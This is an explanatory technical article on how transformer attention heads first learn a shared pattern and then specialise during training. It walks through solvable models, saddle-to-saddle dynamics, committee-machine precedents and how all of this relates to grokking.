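# Two-phase training in transformers: shared structure first, specialisation later, and how this compares with grokking

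## What two-phase training means

Two-phase training is a loose name for several patterns in which a neural network learns one kind of thing early in training and another kind later. One such pattern occurs in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Several attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, first learn the same thing and then take on different roles.

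Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) give an example with only three heads in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer on artificial sequences from a Markov chain, in which the twelve preceding symbols determine the odds of the next one. The twelve positions fall into three groups of four, and the most recent group has the most influence. Before training, each head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see. By step 60, all three heads attend mostly to the most recent group and slightly to the next one. By step 300, one head has moved to the second group and the other two have stayed on the first. By step 1,000, each head attends to a different group, and together they cover all twelve positions.

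The heads look alike at both step 0 and step 60, but for quite different reasons. Much of the difficulty in studying this kind of training is telling these two cases apart.

### Heads, loss and training

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A transformer represents each position in the sequence by a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head as taking a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adding the result to the vector at the current position.

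The weights in that sum come from scores. For a current position i and an earlier position j, the head multiplies the vector at i by one learned matrix to get a "query" and the vector at j by another to get a "key". The score s(i, j) is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant. The attention weight is then

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, k), with the sum running over all positions k up to i.

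The weights are positive and add up to 1. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern, which shows where the head reads. Two other matrices, value and output, determine what the head copies from those positions. A layer adds up the outputs of all its heads.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, which are different from the attention weights just defined. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For next-token prediction, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident correct prediction gives a loss near 0, and p = 1/2 gives about 0.69. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w → w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of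 the step. With weight decay of strength λ, a common version of the update is w → (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w), so every weight also shrinks slightly at every step. This shrinking continues even when the loss and its gradient are close to zero.

Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can use a series of checkpoints to see what every head attended to at each stage. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, public series of checkpoints, such as those of the Pythia language models, allowed researchers to study this history systematically.

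Training data are the examples used to update a model's weights. Test data are examples of the same kind that the researcher holds back. A model can do well on the training data by memorising the answers, but that isn't enough to do well on the test data. A standard task for studying this difference is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 97, 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, and *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) trains small transformers on half of them and tests on the other half. A model with enough weights can memorise the roughly 4,700 training answers, but it needs something closer to a rule to get the rest right.

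*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes how transformers learning algorithmic tasks often go through a long plateau, during which the loss barely changes, followed by a sudden improvement. One possible cause is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some directions. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss ½(1 − ab)² has a saddle at a = b = 0. The gradient is zero there because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow together. If training starts at a = b = ε for some small ε, each weight at first grows in proportion to its own size, so the smaller ε is, the longer the loss stays near ½ before it drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same behaviour in larger networks that start from small weights. Gradient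 descent passes near a sequence of saddles, and the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. This is usually called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so exchanging two heads, together with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this permutation symmetry among the symmetries of multi-head attention. Because of it, the architecture does not assign a role to any particular head. In the three-head case, which head ends up with which group of positions depends only on chance in the starting weights and in the training sequences. Barez and colleagues accordingly describe specialisation as a form of symmetry breaking. The heads become different from each other during training, but the architecture remains symmetric, since exchanging two specialised heads still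 has no effect on the output.

The induction head is probably the best-known specialised head in language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it, so after the sequence A B C A B it predicts C. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it relies on another head, in the first layer, which looks one position back so that each position carries a record of the token before it. The induction head, in the second layer, then searches those records. The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform one identifiable computation.

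### Three claims under one name

The three-head case illustrates one meaning of "two-phase", in which the heads first learn the same pattern (the shared phase) and then take on different roles (specialisation). *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) states this claim exactly for a simplified model. In its task, one token in each sequence carries a signal and the rest are noise. The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions in a D-dimensional space. Each head has its own vector, which it compares with every token. The quantity to follow is m(h, f), the dot product of head h's vector with signal direction f.

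At random initialisation, all these alignments are close to zero. In the unspecialised phase, every head acquires the same set of alignments, m(h) = xμ, up to an error of order 1/√D, where μ is the average signal and x is a positive number shared by all heads. Specialisation has begun once the alignments of at least two heads differ by an amount that does not shrink as D grows. This definition allows some heads to stay alike.

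*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a two-phase account of training, but for features. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some property of the text, such as a word ending or a discourse marker. In this account, a small set of features, called a carrier scaffold, forms very early, persists to the end of training, and provides the structure around which later features are arranged. The rest of training mostly adjusts how those early features influence the model's predictions.

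That claim does not require the features to have ever been alike, and finding such a scaffold would not show that any heads had shared a pattern. One could also call the shared head pattern in the opening case a scaffold, since one head still has it at step 1,000, but that scaffold would be made of a head pattern, and evidence for one sort of scaffold is not evidence for the other.

Work on grokking uses the term in another sense. Grokking is when a model begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In modular addition, accuracy on the training half of the data typically reaches its maximum early, while accuracy on the test half stays near chance and rises steeply only much later. The phases here are periods in the whole model's performance, regardless of what its individual heads are doing.

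De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose a related division into a fast curve-fitting phase and a slower compression phase, in which the network discards details of the input that do not help it predict the answer. They measure the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), which should rise during fitting and fall during compression. They argue that compression causes the late generalisation. Even so, the two need separate measurements, because generalisation is defined by test accuracy and compression happens inside the network.

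Grokking and the two-phase development of heads can also occur independently. Sagitova and colleagues draw new sequences for every training step, so their model has no fixed set of examples to memorise, and its training loss equals its test loss on average. Grokking cannot occur under those conditions, but heads can still share a pattern and then split. Conversely, grokking is defined only by training and test performance, so the definition applies equally to a network with one head or none.

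### What would count as a shared phase

Similar attention patterns alone do not establish a shared phase, which requires that heads have learned the same thing. In a typical untrained transformer, the query and key matrices hold small random numbers, so the attention scores are all close to zero. The formula for attention weights turns these nearly equal scores into nearly equal weights. Every head therefore attends almost evenly to everything, and all the patterns look the same before any of the heads has learned anything.

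A simplified version of the opening case, in which each head can see twelve positions, shows how misleading this can be. Verma averages cosine similarity, one measure of likeness, over all pairs of heads. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two attention patterns divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the patterns are proportional and 0 when they have no position in common. Three untrained heads, each with a weight of 1/12 on every position, have a similarity of 1. Three heads that have learned to put 1/4 on each of the four most influential positions also have a similarity of 1. Once each head reads only from its own group, the similarity is 0.

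A fall in similarity is no better as evidence of two phases, because the measure would also have dropped from 1 to 0 if the heads had gone straight from even attention to three separate groups. Someone who had saved checkpoints only at steps 0 and 1,000 could not tell whether there had been a shared phase in between.

A second quantity, tied to the structure of the data, distinguishes untrained heads from heads that have learned the shared pattern. The share of attention on the most influential group is 1/3 for an untrained head in the simplified case and 1 for a head that has learned the pattern. A convincing demonstration of two-phase training would show all the heads moving from their starting state towards the same informative positions while remaining similar to one another, and diverging only later. It needs a checkpoint from before training as a baseline and several more from during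 training.

Whether heads appear similar also depends on what is compared. Untrained heads have similar attention patterns, but their weights are independent random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. By Sagitova and colleagues' measure of overlap, untrained heads are therefore unrelated, and a common component appears only when they begin to align with the average signal. This kind of comparison largely avoids the false positive at step 0, but it requires knowing which directions in the data count as signal. Researchers know these directions in artificial tasks because they put them there, but nobody has a list of them for ordinary text.

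Heads can also become alike late in training without sharing anything they have learned. If weight decay is strong enough to drive the query and key matrices towards zero, the attention scores also approach zero and attention becomes uniform again. On a similarity curve, this could look like a return to a shared pattern. Two heads with identical attention patterns may also copy different information from the same positions, because the patterns show only where the heads attend. Showing that they have learned the same thing also requires comparing their value and output matrices.

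Features also need a baseline, because a network with random weights already responds more strongly to some tokens than to others. A feature visible early in training may therefore be partly an accident of the starting weights. Stecher and colleagues examine seven checkpoints, including one from before the first update, so they can separate features that were already weakly active from features that appeared during training.

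## Why identical attention heads first learn the same thing and then split

Sagitova and colleagues chose a task simple enough that a few equations describe all of training. The equations explain why heads that start out unrelated learn the same pattern, why that pattern is unstable, and what determines how long it lasts.

### Finding the one informative token

The task builds on single-location regression, in which only one token in each sequence determines the answer and that token's position varies. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduced single-location regression and showed that a simplified attention layer learns to find the token. The newer model adds several signal directions and several heads.

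Each of the L tokens in a sequence is a vector of D random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The informative token also contains the signal

s = θ(1)k\*(1) + … + θ(F)k\*(F).

The F fixed directions k\* are random vectors of length about 1, while the strengths θ change from one sequence to the next. The model has to output the informative token.

In the main worked example, D is 10,000 and the signal has length 2, while the noise in the same token has a length of about 100. But along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. So a head that compares the tokens along the right direction can pick out the informative one fairly often, while a head with a random direction does no better than chance.

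Head h scores each token by its dot product with the head's vector, k(h). The usual formula, known as softmax, turns these scores into attention weights, and the model averages the outputs of its H heads. There is no value matrix, so performance depends entirely on where the heads attend. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the informative token, divided by D. When D is large, it becomes

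loss = average over sequences of Σ (δ(ℓ) − a(ℓ))².

Here a(ℓ) is the attention on token ℓ, averaged over the heads, and δ(ℓ) is 1 for the informative token and 0 for the others. Attention spread evenly over ten tokens gives 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, and attention entirely on the informative token gives 0.

Two sets of numbers summarise the heads: their alignments m(h, f) with the signal directions, and their overlaps q(h, h′), which are dot products between the heads' vectors. Physicists call such summaries order parameters. For large D, the loss depends on the weights only through these numbers, so they determine how training proceeds. With two heads and two directions, four alignments and three overlaps replace 20,000 weights. In these equations, time τ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps.

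### Why every head moves towards the mean signal

At the start, each k(h) is a random vector whose length is about η, the initial scale. Its alignments are of order η/√D. With η = 1 and D = 10,000, they are about 0.01, close enough to zero to ignore for now.

Suppose head h acquires small alignments m(h, 1), …, m(h, F). Its score for the informative token then changes by Σ m(h, f)θ(f). Averaged over sequences, the change is Σ m(h, f)μ(f), where μ is the mean of θ. A higher score moves attention onto the informative token and away from the rest, and both effects lower the loss. Alignment with a direction perpendicular to μ raises the score in some sequences and lowers it in others, with no net gain to first order. Near zero, then, the alignments of every head obey

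dm(h)/dτ = cμ, with c > 0.

The constant c is the same for all heads because swapping heads does not change the loss, and c does not depend on D. All the heads therefore reach m(h) = xμ, with x of order 1, in a time that does not depend on D.

Learning the shared direction takes somewhat more than order D sequences. The number of sequences equals τ times the batch size divided by the learning rate, and the equations hold only if the learning rate divided by the batch size is well below 1/D, because with larger steps the random errors in D dimensions add up and distort the path.

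The shared learning phase requires a nonzero μ. If the signal averages to zero, nothing pushes the heads in a common direction, and they stay near zero alignment until they split. The loss can still plateau at the start, so a plateau followed by a split is not enough to show that the heads once shared a pattern.

This also limits what testing the model on more realistic data can show. Sagitova and colleagues trained ten heads to find a handwritten digit among five patches, four of which contained only noise. Before training, they subtracted the average digit from every image, which removed the mean signal that would have produced a shared phase. The experiment therefore bears only on how heads split.

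### How small differences grow

Once the heads have equal alignments, permutation symmetry makes their average gradients equal too. They would therefore stay equal under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In actual training, the heads are only nearly equal, because differences of order η/√D are left over from their random starting vectors and the noise in each training step adds more.

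Whether such differences grow depends on the shape of the loss. In an example with two heads and ten tokens, the informative token carries a signal along one direction, positive in half the sequences and negative in the other half. Each head is aligned with this direction just enough to raise or lower the informative token's score by 1, depending on the signal's sign. If we ignore noise in the scores for now, the token's attention weight is 0.23 when its score rises and 0.04 when it falls.

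If both heads are aligned the same way, both do well in half of the sequences and badly in the other half, and the loss is 0.84. If they are aligned in opposite ways, in each sequence one of them does well, so the averaged weight is always about 0.14 and the loss is 0.83. Both losses are lower than the 0.9 from even attention. Noise increases the advantage of opposite alignment, because each head also responds to the random component of every token along the direction it is aligned with, and these responses largely cancel in the average when the two heads point in opposite ways.

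The general result has the same form. For small alignments perpendicular to μ, the loss is approximately

constant + A|M|² + B·V(M) − C Σ V(m(h)),

where M is the sum of the heads' alignments, V(m) is the variance of Σ m(f)θ(f) across sequences, and A, B and C are positive whenever there are at least three tokens. When the alignments add up to zero, the terms in A and B vanish and only the negative term remains. The loss then falls as the heads move apart, which makes the shared pattern a saddle.

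Near a saddle of this kind, a difference d between heads grows as d(τ) = d(0)exp(cτ), where c is now the rate of growth along the direction in which the heads split. Since d(0) is of order η/√D, reaching some fixed size Δ takes

τ ≈ (1/c) log(Δ√D/η),

which grows like log D. Exponential growth also explains why the split looks sudden. A difference takes as long to grow from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1, but only the later part of the growth is visible on a plot of the alignments.

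The rate c is proportional to the variance of the signal along a given direction. Heads therefore split first along the direction with the largest variance, and splitting along a direction with half that variance would take about twice as long, all else equal. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of θ, the perpendicular axes along which the signal strengths vary independently.

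The split needs on the order of D log D sequences, but Sagitova and colleagues prove a weaker bound of order D^(1+2ζ) log D, for any ζ > 0, and only for a signal with zero mean. They expect the same reasoning to work after a shared phase. Their analysis of the split also assumes a small mean signal and a small initial scale, although their simulations show the same sequence of phases at larger values.

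### Two heads and 10,000 dimensions

The published example has two heads, ten tokens, two signal directions and an initial scale of 1. Direction 1 always has strength √2. Direction 2 has strength √2 or −√2 with equal probability, so it averages to zero and the mean signal lies entirely along direction 1.

Both heads begin to align with direction 1 at about τ = 1. Their alignments with direction 2 stay close to zero until about τ = 10, when one starts to rise and the other to fall. With the learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 10,000 sequences used in the simulations, these times correspond to 50 and 500 steps, or half a million and five million sequences. The simulated alignments closely follow the equations when the equations start from each run's initial alignments. These initial values vary between runs, so the time of the split does too.

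The authors conjecture that, for large D, this variation becomes negligible and the splitting time becomes proportional to log(√D/η). With η = 1, raising D from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases the logarithm from 4.6 to 6.9, a factor of 1.5. The heads would then split at about τ = 15 instead of 10, but would still learn the shared direction at about τ = 1.

The amount of data needed rises much faster. If the batch size grows with D and the learning rate stays at 0.02, a split at τ = 15 takes 750 steps of a million sequences each, or 750 million sequences in total, which is 150 times as many as before. Reducing the initial scale from 1 to 0.1 at the original D would also delay the split by a factor of 1.5, since the logarithm would again be log 1,000.

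The figure of 15 is approximate because the conjecture leaves out corrections that matter less as D grows. Support for the conjecture comes from the exponential-growth argument above and from simulations with 100 runs at each setting, in which the spread of the rescaled splitting times narrows as D increases.

### Later splits, mixed roles and redundant heads

After the first split, the heads reach another saddle, where they have not yet learned the directions with smaller variance, and then leave it in the same way. If two directions have equal variance, the heads learn both at once.

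Each head ends up with a combination of directions rather than a single direction of its own. With four heads and two directions, the first split may give the heads the signs +, +, −, − along direction 1. The second split also tends to be even and unrelated to the first, so the signs along direction 2 may be +, −, +, −. Each head then has a different combination of signs. Eight heads with three directions similarly end up with the eight possible combinations. A researcher who expected one direction per head could think these fully specialised heads had failed to specialise.

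Heads can also change roles late in training. With eight heads, chance differences at the start sometimes put too many heads in one group after a split. In the simulations, a misplaced head can later move to the other group, so a checkpoint saved just after a split may not show the final arrangement.

Some heads add little even at the end of training. In a test with eight heads and four signal directions, about four heads could be removed without much loss of performance. In this model, such heads still add noise. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head whose vector does not match the current signal must still attend to something, and the resulting noise makes up 1/H of the output. If a signal and its exact opposite can both occur, no choice of weights brings the error of these softmax heads to zero.

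Sagitova and colleagues also tried a version they call Bayes-softmax, which normalises the scores across all heads together, so a poorly matched head contributes almost nothing. Each of its heads tends to learn a single direction. In the digit task, too, each standard softmax head learned a blend of digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct digits. The mixed roles therefore depend on how the layer normalises its heads' scores as well as on the data.

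It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a full transformer. The model has one layer and no value matrices, output matrices or residual connection. A value matrix could scale down an unhelpful head, or separate signal from noise if they occupied different parts of the space. Giving each head one learned output weight helps only partly, because the weight cannot adjust to the current sequence.

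### What changes in in-context regression

In other solvable models, heads specialise without first learning a common pattern. Several of these models use in-context linear regression, where each sequence contains pairs of inputs x and answers y = w·x. The vector w is new in every sequence, so the model has to work out w from the examples and apply it to a final x.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyses this task for attention without the softmax. In the simplest form of the version with separate keys and queries, each head has an output weight v, a key vector k and a query vector q. Its contribution is the product of v, β·k and q·x, where β is the average of yx over the examples. If all the weights are near zero, changing only one of them hardly affects the product, so the gradient is almost zero and no push comparable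 to cμ starts the heads moving together.

Training then proceeds from saddle to saddle. At each drop in the loss, one head aligns with one eigenvector of the input covariance, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue, while the other heads stay roughly where they are. In an experiment with four heads and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four steps. For long sequences, the formula for the plateaus gives losses of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before the loss reaches 0. The time to learn an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ scales as 1/λ², so from the same start, the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1 would take about 16 times as long to learn as the one with eigenvalue 0.4.

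The equations also suggest why a single head learns each direction. While v is small, it obeys dv/dτ ∝ λ²v², so a head whose v starts twice as large needs half as long to grow, and the head with the largest initial v outgrows the rest. The length of the plateau is proportional to 1/v(0), so it is far more sensitive to the initial scale than in the single-location model, where the dependence is logarithmic.

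Merging each head's key and query into one matrix U changes the outcome, even with the same data. Each U now receives the same update, scaled by that head's v. Heads that start near zero become and stay scaled copies of one another, so the loss drops only once and the shared phase isn't followed by specialisation. Near the initial saddle, all heads grow in proportion to their size and at the same relative rate, so the time to leave it is again logarithmic in the initial scale.

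Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between one drop in the loss and several when they restored the softmax. They also found that larger initial weights shorten the plateaus, and that at the largest scale the loss decays without a plateau. In a more realistic version where each head has several pairs of key and query vectors, a long plateau occurs only when a new head has to start growing. With eight directions and four pairs per head, only two of the eight plateaus were conspicuous. A model can therefore learn many more directions than there are visible stages in training.

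The single-location model in effect merges each head's key and query into one vector. If the two were separate and both started very small, the gradient would nearly vanish at the start, as in the results above, and the heads would probably go through an extra plateau before they learned the mean signal.

In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) kept the softmax and trained the model on several regression tasks at once. They prove that training passes through a slow warm-up, a brief emergence phase in which the loss falls quickly, and convergence, by which time one head handles each task. For most of the warm-up, the attention weights stay close to their initial values and the loss is about as high as for a model that outputs zero, so the heads have not learned a common pattern during this plateau.

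The head that starts with the largest output weight for a task specialises in that task. A larger output weight makes the matching attention weights grow faster, which in turn makes the output weight grow faster. The theorem requires at least as many heads as tasks, weights already structured to match the tasks, and a clear initial leader for each task. The last assumption is strong because the theorem requires the leader's relative advantage to stay above a fixed minimum, whereas in the single-location model the differences that decide the split shrink as D grows.

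Redundant heads do little harm because the output weights of the losing heads shrink towards zero. They would do more harm if the model always averaged the heads' outputs equally. Training does not always produce one head per task in this setting either. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a regime in a similar model where the numbers of heads and tasks lead the heads to represent several tasks in superposition.

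### The symmetric plateau of the 1990s

Researchers knew about a shared phase followed by a split long before transformers. Saad and Solla studied a soft committee machine, a network that adds the outputs of its hidden units with equal weight, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. They trained such a student network to imitate a fixed teacher network, with a fresh example at every step. They tracked the overlaps between student units and between student and teacher units, which play the same role as q and m in the attention model.

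With three units in each network, the student units quickly become alike. Each has an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher unit, whereas in a perfect solution each would have an overlap of 1 with one teacher unit and 0 with the other two. The error then stays on a plateau at about 0.02. The student units have still learned something about the task, since they all point along the sum of the teacher's vectors. In general, a shared phase requires some component that every unit can use. In the attention model that component is the mean signal, but here the inputs average to zero, and the units share the direction of the teacher's summed vectors instead.

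The symmetric state is unstable. If a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit increases by a small amount r, its overlaps with the other two fall by r/2 each, and the imbalance grows until each student unit matches a different teacher unit. Random starting vectors in N dimensions have overlaps of order 1/√N, but Saad and Solla started with overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹². Under exponential growth, an initial difference of 10⁻¹² takes about six times as long to become visible as one of 0.01, so their long plateau is partly a result of this choice.

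As in the attention model, their units all specialise at once if the teacher's units are equally important. Otherwise they specialise one after another, beginning with the most relevant.

Later work on committee machines showed that the length of the plateau depends on both the training method and the symmetry. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* describes learning rules, optimised for this problem, that greatly shorten the plateau. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units resemble one another. With natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's output instead of its weights, the plateau disappears in the limit of a low learning rate. The log D splitting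 time applies to plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately.

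## How heads leave a shared pattern one at a time

In the single-location model, heads have no value matrices, so they can differ only in where they attend. Yüksel and colleagues studied heads that also learn what to do with the symbols they read. These heads leave the shared pattern one at a time. While one is leaving, the others change their value matrices to cancel the errors it causes. The evidence comes partly from the three-head transformer in the opening case and from theorems about a simplified version of its task.

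### A Markov chain with unequal groups

The Markov chain of the opening case uses 50 symbols. Each sequence starts with 12 random symbols, and the chain generates 20 more. Of the three groups of four positions, group 1 is the most recent and group 3 the furthest back. The 50 possible next symbols have the scores

A(1)x(1) + A(2)x(2) + A(3)x(3),

where x(k) lists each symbol's share of the four positions in group k, and A(k) is a fixed 50 × 50 matrix, known as a feature matrix. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

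Each feature matrix is a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves vector lengths, multiplied by a constant that sets the group's importance. The constants are 28.9, 17 and 10, so each group has 1.7 times the influence of the group behind it. If the four symbols in a group are all different, group 1 typically raises or lowers a symbol's score by about 2, group 2 by about 1.2 and group 3 by about 0.7. The design imitates ordinary text, in which nearby words usually matter more than distant ones for predicting the next word.

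A single layer with three heads can solve the task if head k spreads its attention over group k and uses A(k) as its value matrix. However, the data do not require this division. In a smaller task with two heads and two positions, one head could give the positions weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and the other 1/3 and 2/3. With the value matrices 2A(1) − A(2) and 2A(2) − A(1), these blended heads produce exactly the same scores as two heads that each attend to one position. Training consistently produced the separate heads, so their distinct roles at the end result from how the heads learn.

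### Stages in the heads and in the predictions

Yüksel and colleagues call the shared phase competitive, because all the heads converge on the same positions, and specialisation cooperative. The model trains on 9,000 sequences in batches of 3,000, so each pass through the data takes three steps. The heads share group 1 after 20 passes (step 60), one has moved to group 2 after 100 passes (step 300), and all three have separate roles after about 333 passes (step 1,000).

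To find out whether the model also learned the feature matrices in stages, the researchers compared its predictions with those of three reference predictors. The first uses only the group 1 term of the formula above, the second uses groups 1 and 2, and the third uses all three. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical. The model first came close to the group 1 predictor, then to the two-group predictor, and finally to the three-group predictor.

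Dropping terms from the formula does not quite give the best prediction from four symbols, which would average over all possible values of the other eight. A second comparison avoids this problem by using transformers trained with access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 symbols. The unrestricted model's predictions approached theirs in the same order. So at step 60 the heads have learned both where group 1 is and roughly what its symbols imply. This is stronger evidence of a shared phase than similar attention patterns alone.

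Other sequence tasks have plateaus of the same kind. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studied sequences that each follow their own random rule. The model has to infer the rule by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the same symbols. When the rule depended on the last three symbols, the plateaus in the loss matched the losses of predictors that used none, one or two of them.

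Varre and colleagues' explanation of the plateau does not depend on the heads being alike. The gradient for each weight is the average of the model's prediction error times the sensitivity of its output to that weight. If the model makes the best possible prediction from the last symbol, and its sensitivity depends only on that symbol and the sequence's rule, then the errors caused by ignoring earlier symbols average to zero, and so does the gradient. They prove that this holds in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. A plateau can therefore show that a model is using part of the context without showing that several heads share a pattern.

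### One matrix for each position

To explain the run, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the Markov chain with a regression problem. The input is a list of T random vectors. The correct output is the sum of a few of them, each multiplied by its own feature matrix, plus noise. Each group now contains a single position. Head h averages the input vectors with attention weights a(h, i), which depend only on the position i, and multiplies the result by its value matrix V(h).

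If the vectors at different positions are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions, errors at one position cannot offset errors at another on average. The loss then splits into separate terms:

loss = ½ Σ |G(i) − P(i)|² + constant, where P(i) = Σ a(h, i)V(h).

The loss sums over positions, and P(i) sums over heads. G(i) is the matrix the task applies at position i, and P(i) is the matrix the heads jointly apply there. The size |·| of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Stacking the matrices G(i) gives a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. Each head can contribute only one matrix, repeated at every position with different weights. Learning the task means finding a few such contributions that add up to the tensor. Mathematicians call this problem tensor factorisation.

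The simulation has three heads and 40 positions, three of which matter. The feature matrices at these positions have sizes m(1) = 2.89, m(2) = 1.7 and m(3) = 1. If all value matrices start at zero, the summed squared error starts at 2.89² + 1.7² + 1² = 12.24. It falls to a plateau at 3.89 when the heads have learned position 1, to another at 1 when they have also learned position 2, and to 0 at the end.

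Let U(k) be the feature matrix for position k, scaled to size 1, so that G(k) = m(k)U(k). With even attention, each value matrix first moves towards the average of all the matrices G(i). This gives the heads a common push, as the mean signal does in the single-location model. Attention cannot change yet, because a head with a zero value matrix produces the same output wherever it attends. Once the value matrices begin to grow, attention to position i increases in proportion to m(i)² minus the average of m² over all positions, where m is zero for positions that do not matter. In the simulated example, this initial increase is about three times as large for position 1 as for position 2, and nearly twelve times as large as for position 3.

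Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed nearly the same model, but with one head and one relevant position. They also found that the value matrix has to change first. The loss starts on a long plateau, because uniform attention gives the relevant position a weight of only 1/T, where T is the sequence length. The value matrix and attention then improve each other's training signal, and the loss drops sharply. In their simulations, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to T and to the square root of the vectors' dimension. It also grew with both in a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, but with different exponents (about 0.8 for sequence length and 1.3 for dimension).

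The first theorem of Yüksel and colleagues covers several heads that start exactly equal and therefore stay equal. It shows that every head ends with its full attention on position 1 and with the value matrix m(1)U(1)/h, where h is the number of heads. Three heads, for example, each supply a third of the total required for position 1. The starting value matrix and attention must favour position 1 at least as much as any other position. Even attention and zero values meet this condition. The proof shows that training preserves this ordering and never raises the loss, and that only one resting point is compatible with the ordering.

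### How long nearly equal heads stay together

The second theorem compares slightly different heads with the idealised path of equal ones. If every head starts within a distance ε of that path, in both its attention and its value matrix, then its distance at time τ is at most

ε exp(cτ), for τ up to log(1/ε)/(2c),

where the constant c depends on the task, the number of heads and the starting values. Time is measured as in the single-location model, except that training is now idealised gradient flow.

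With c = 1 and an initial difference of 0.01, the guarantee lasts 2.3 units of time, and the heads are at most 0.1 from the ideal path when it ends. With an initial difference of 0.0001, it lasts 4.6 units and the final distance is at most 0.01. With 10⁻⁸, it lasts 9.2 units and the final distance is at most 0.0001. Squaring the initial difference therefore doubles the guaranteed period. Because this period grows without limit as ε shrinks, heads that start close enough together must all come near the shared pattern before it ends.

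The logarithm resembles the one in the splitting time of the single-location model, but this theorem only limits how fast the heads can diverge and does not show that they will.

The guarantee is also very loose. In the proof, c scales with (R + 1)², where R bounds the size of the value matrices. In the simulated example, R is about 6, so (R + 1)² is about 50, and the heads start about 0.002 from the ideal path. Even if the remaining constant factor is only 1, the theorem guarantees coupling for about 0.06 units of time, whereas the first head begins to leave around τ = 25. The theorem therefore explains why a smaller initial difference should prolong the shared phase, but it cannot predict how long that phase lasts.

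### How one head leaves and the others compensate

A head with all its attention on position 1 cannot leave the shared pattern. Softmax becomes less responsive as one weight approaches 1, and at 1 the gradient for the attention scores is zero. In practice, each head keeps a little attention on other positions, so the gradient is not exactly zero.

Suppose a head attends almost entirely to position 1, with a small weight δ on position 2 and even less on the remaining positions. Its value matrix moves towards U(2) at a rate of about δm(2), while its attention changes at a rate of order δ³. With δ = 0.01, the value matrix moves at about 0.017 per unit of time and the attention at roughly a millionth. The head therefore starts to acquire the value matrix for position 2 while still reading mostly from position 1.

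This produces an unwanted output, because the head applies part of U(2) to the wrong vector. The heads that stay on position 1 can remove the error by learning the opposite component. If V′ is the departing head's value matrix and a is the attention it still gives to position 1, the best value matrix for each of the other h − 1 heads is

V = [m(1)U(1) − aV′]/(h − 1).

For example, suppose there are three heads, with V′ = 0.96U(1) + 0.5U(2), a = 0.9 and m(1) = 2.89. Each of the other two heads should then have the value matrix 1.01U(1) − 0.225U(2). At position 1, the U(2) components cancel, because 0.9 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.225 = 0. The U(1) components of the two remaining heads have also grown slightly, which makes up for the departing head's reduced contribution.

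As the departing head acquires more of U(2), reading from position 2 becomes more useful. Its attention shifts there, which strengthens the signal for U(2). As its attention to position 1 falls, the other heads have less to compensate for, and their negative components shrink. At the end of this stage, the departed head has the value matrix 1.7U(2), and the two heads still on position 1 each have 1.445U(1).

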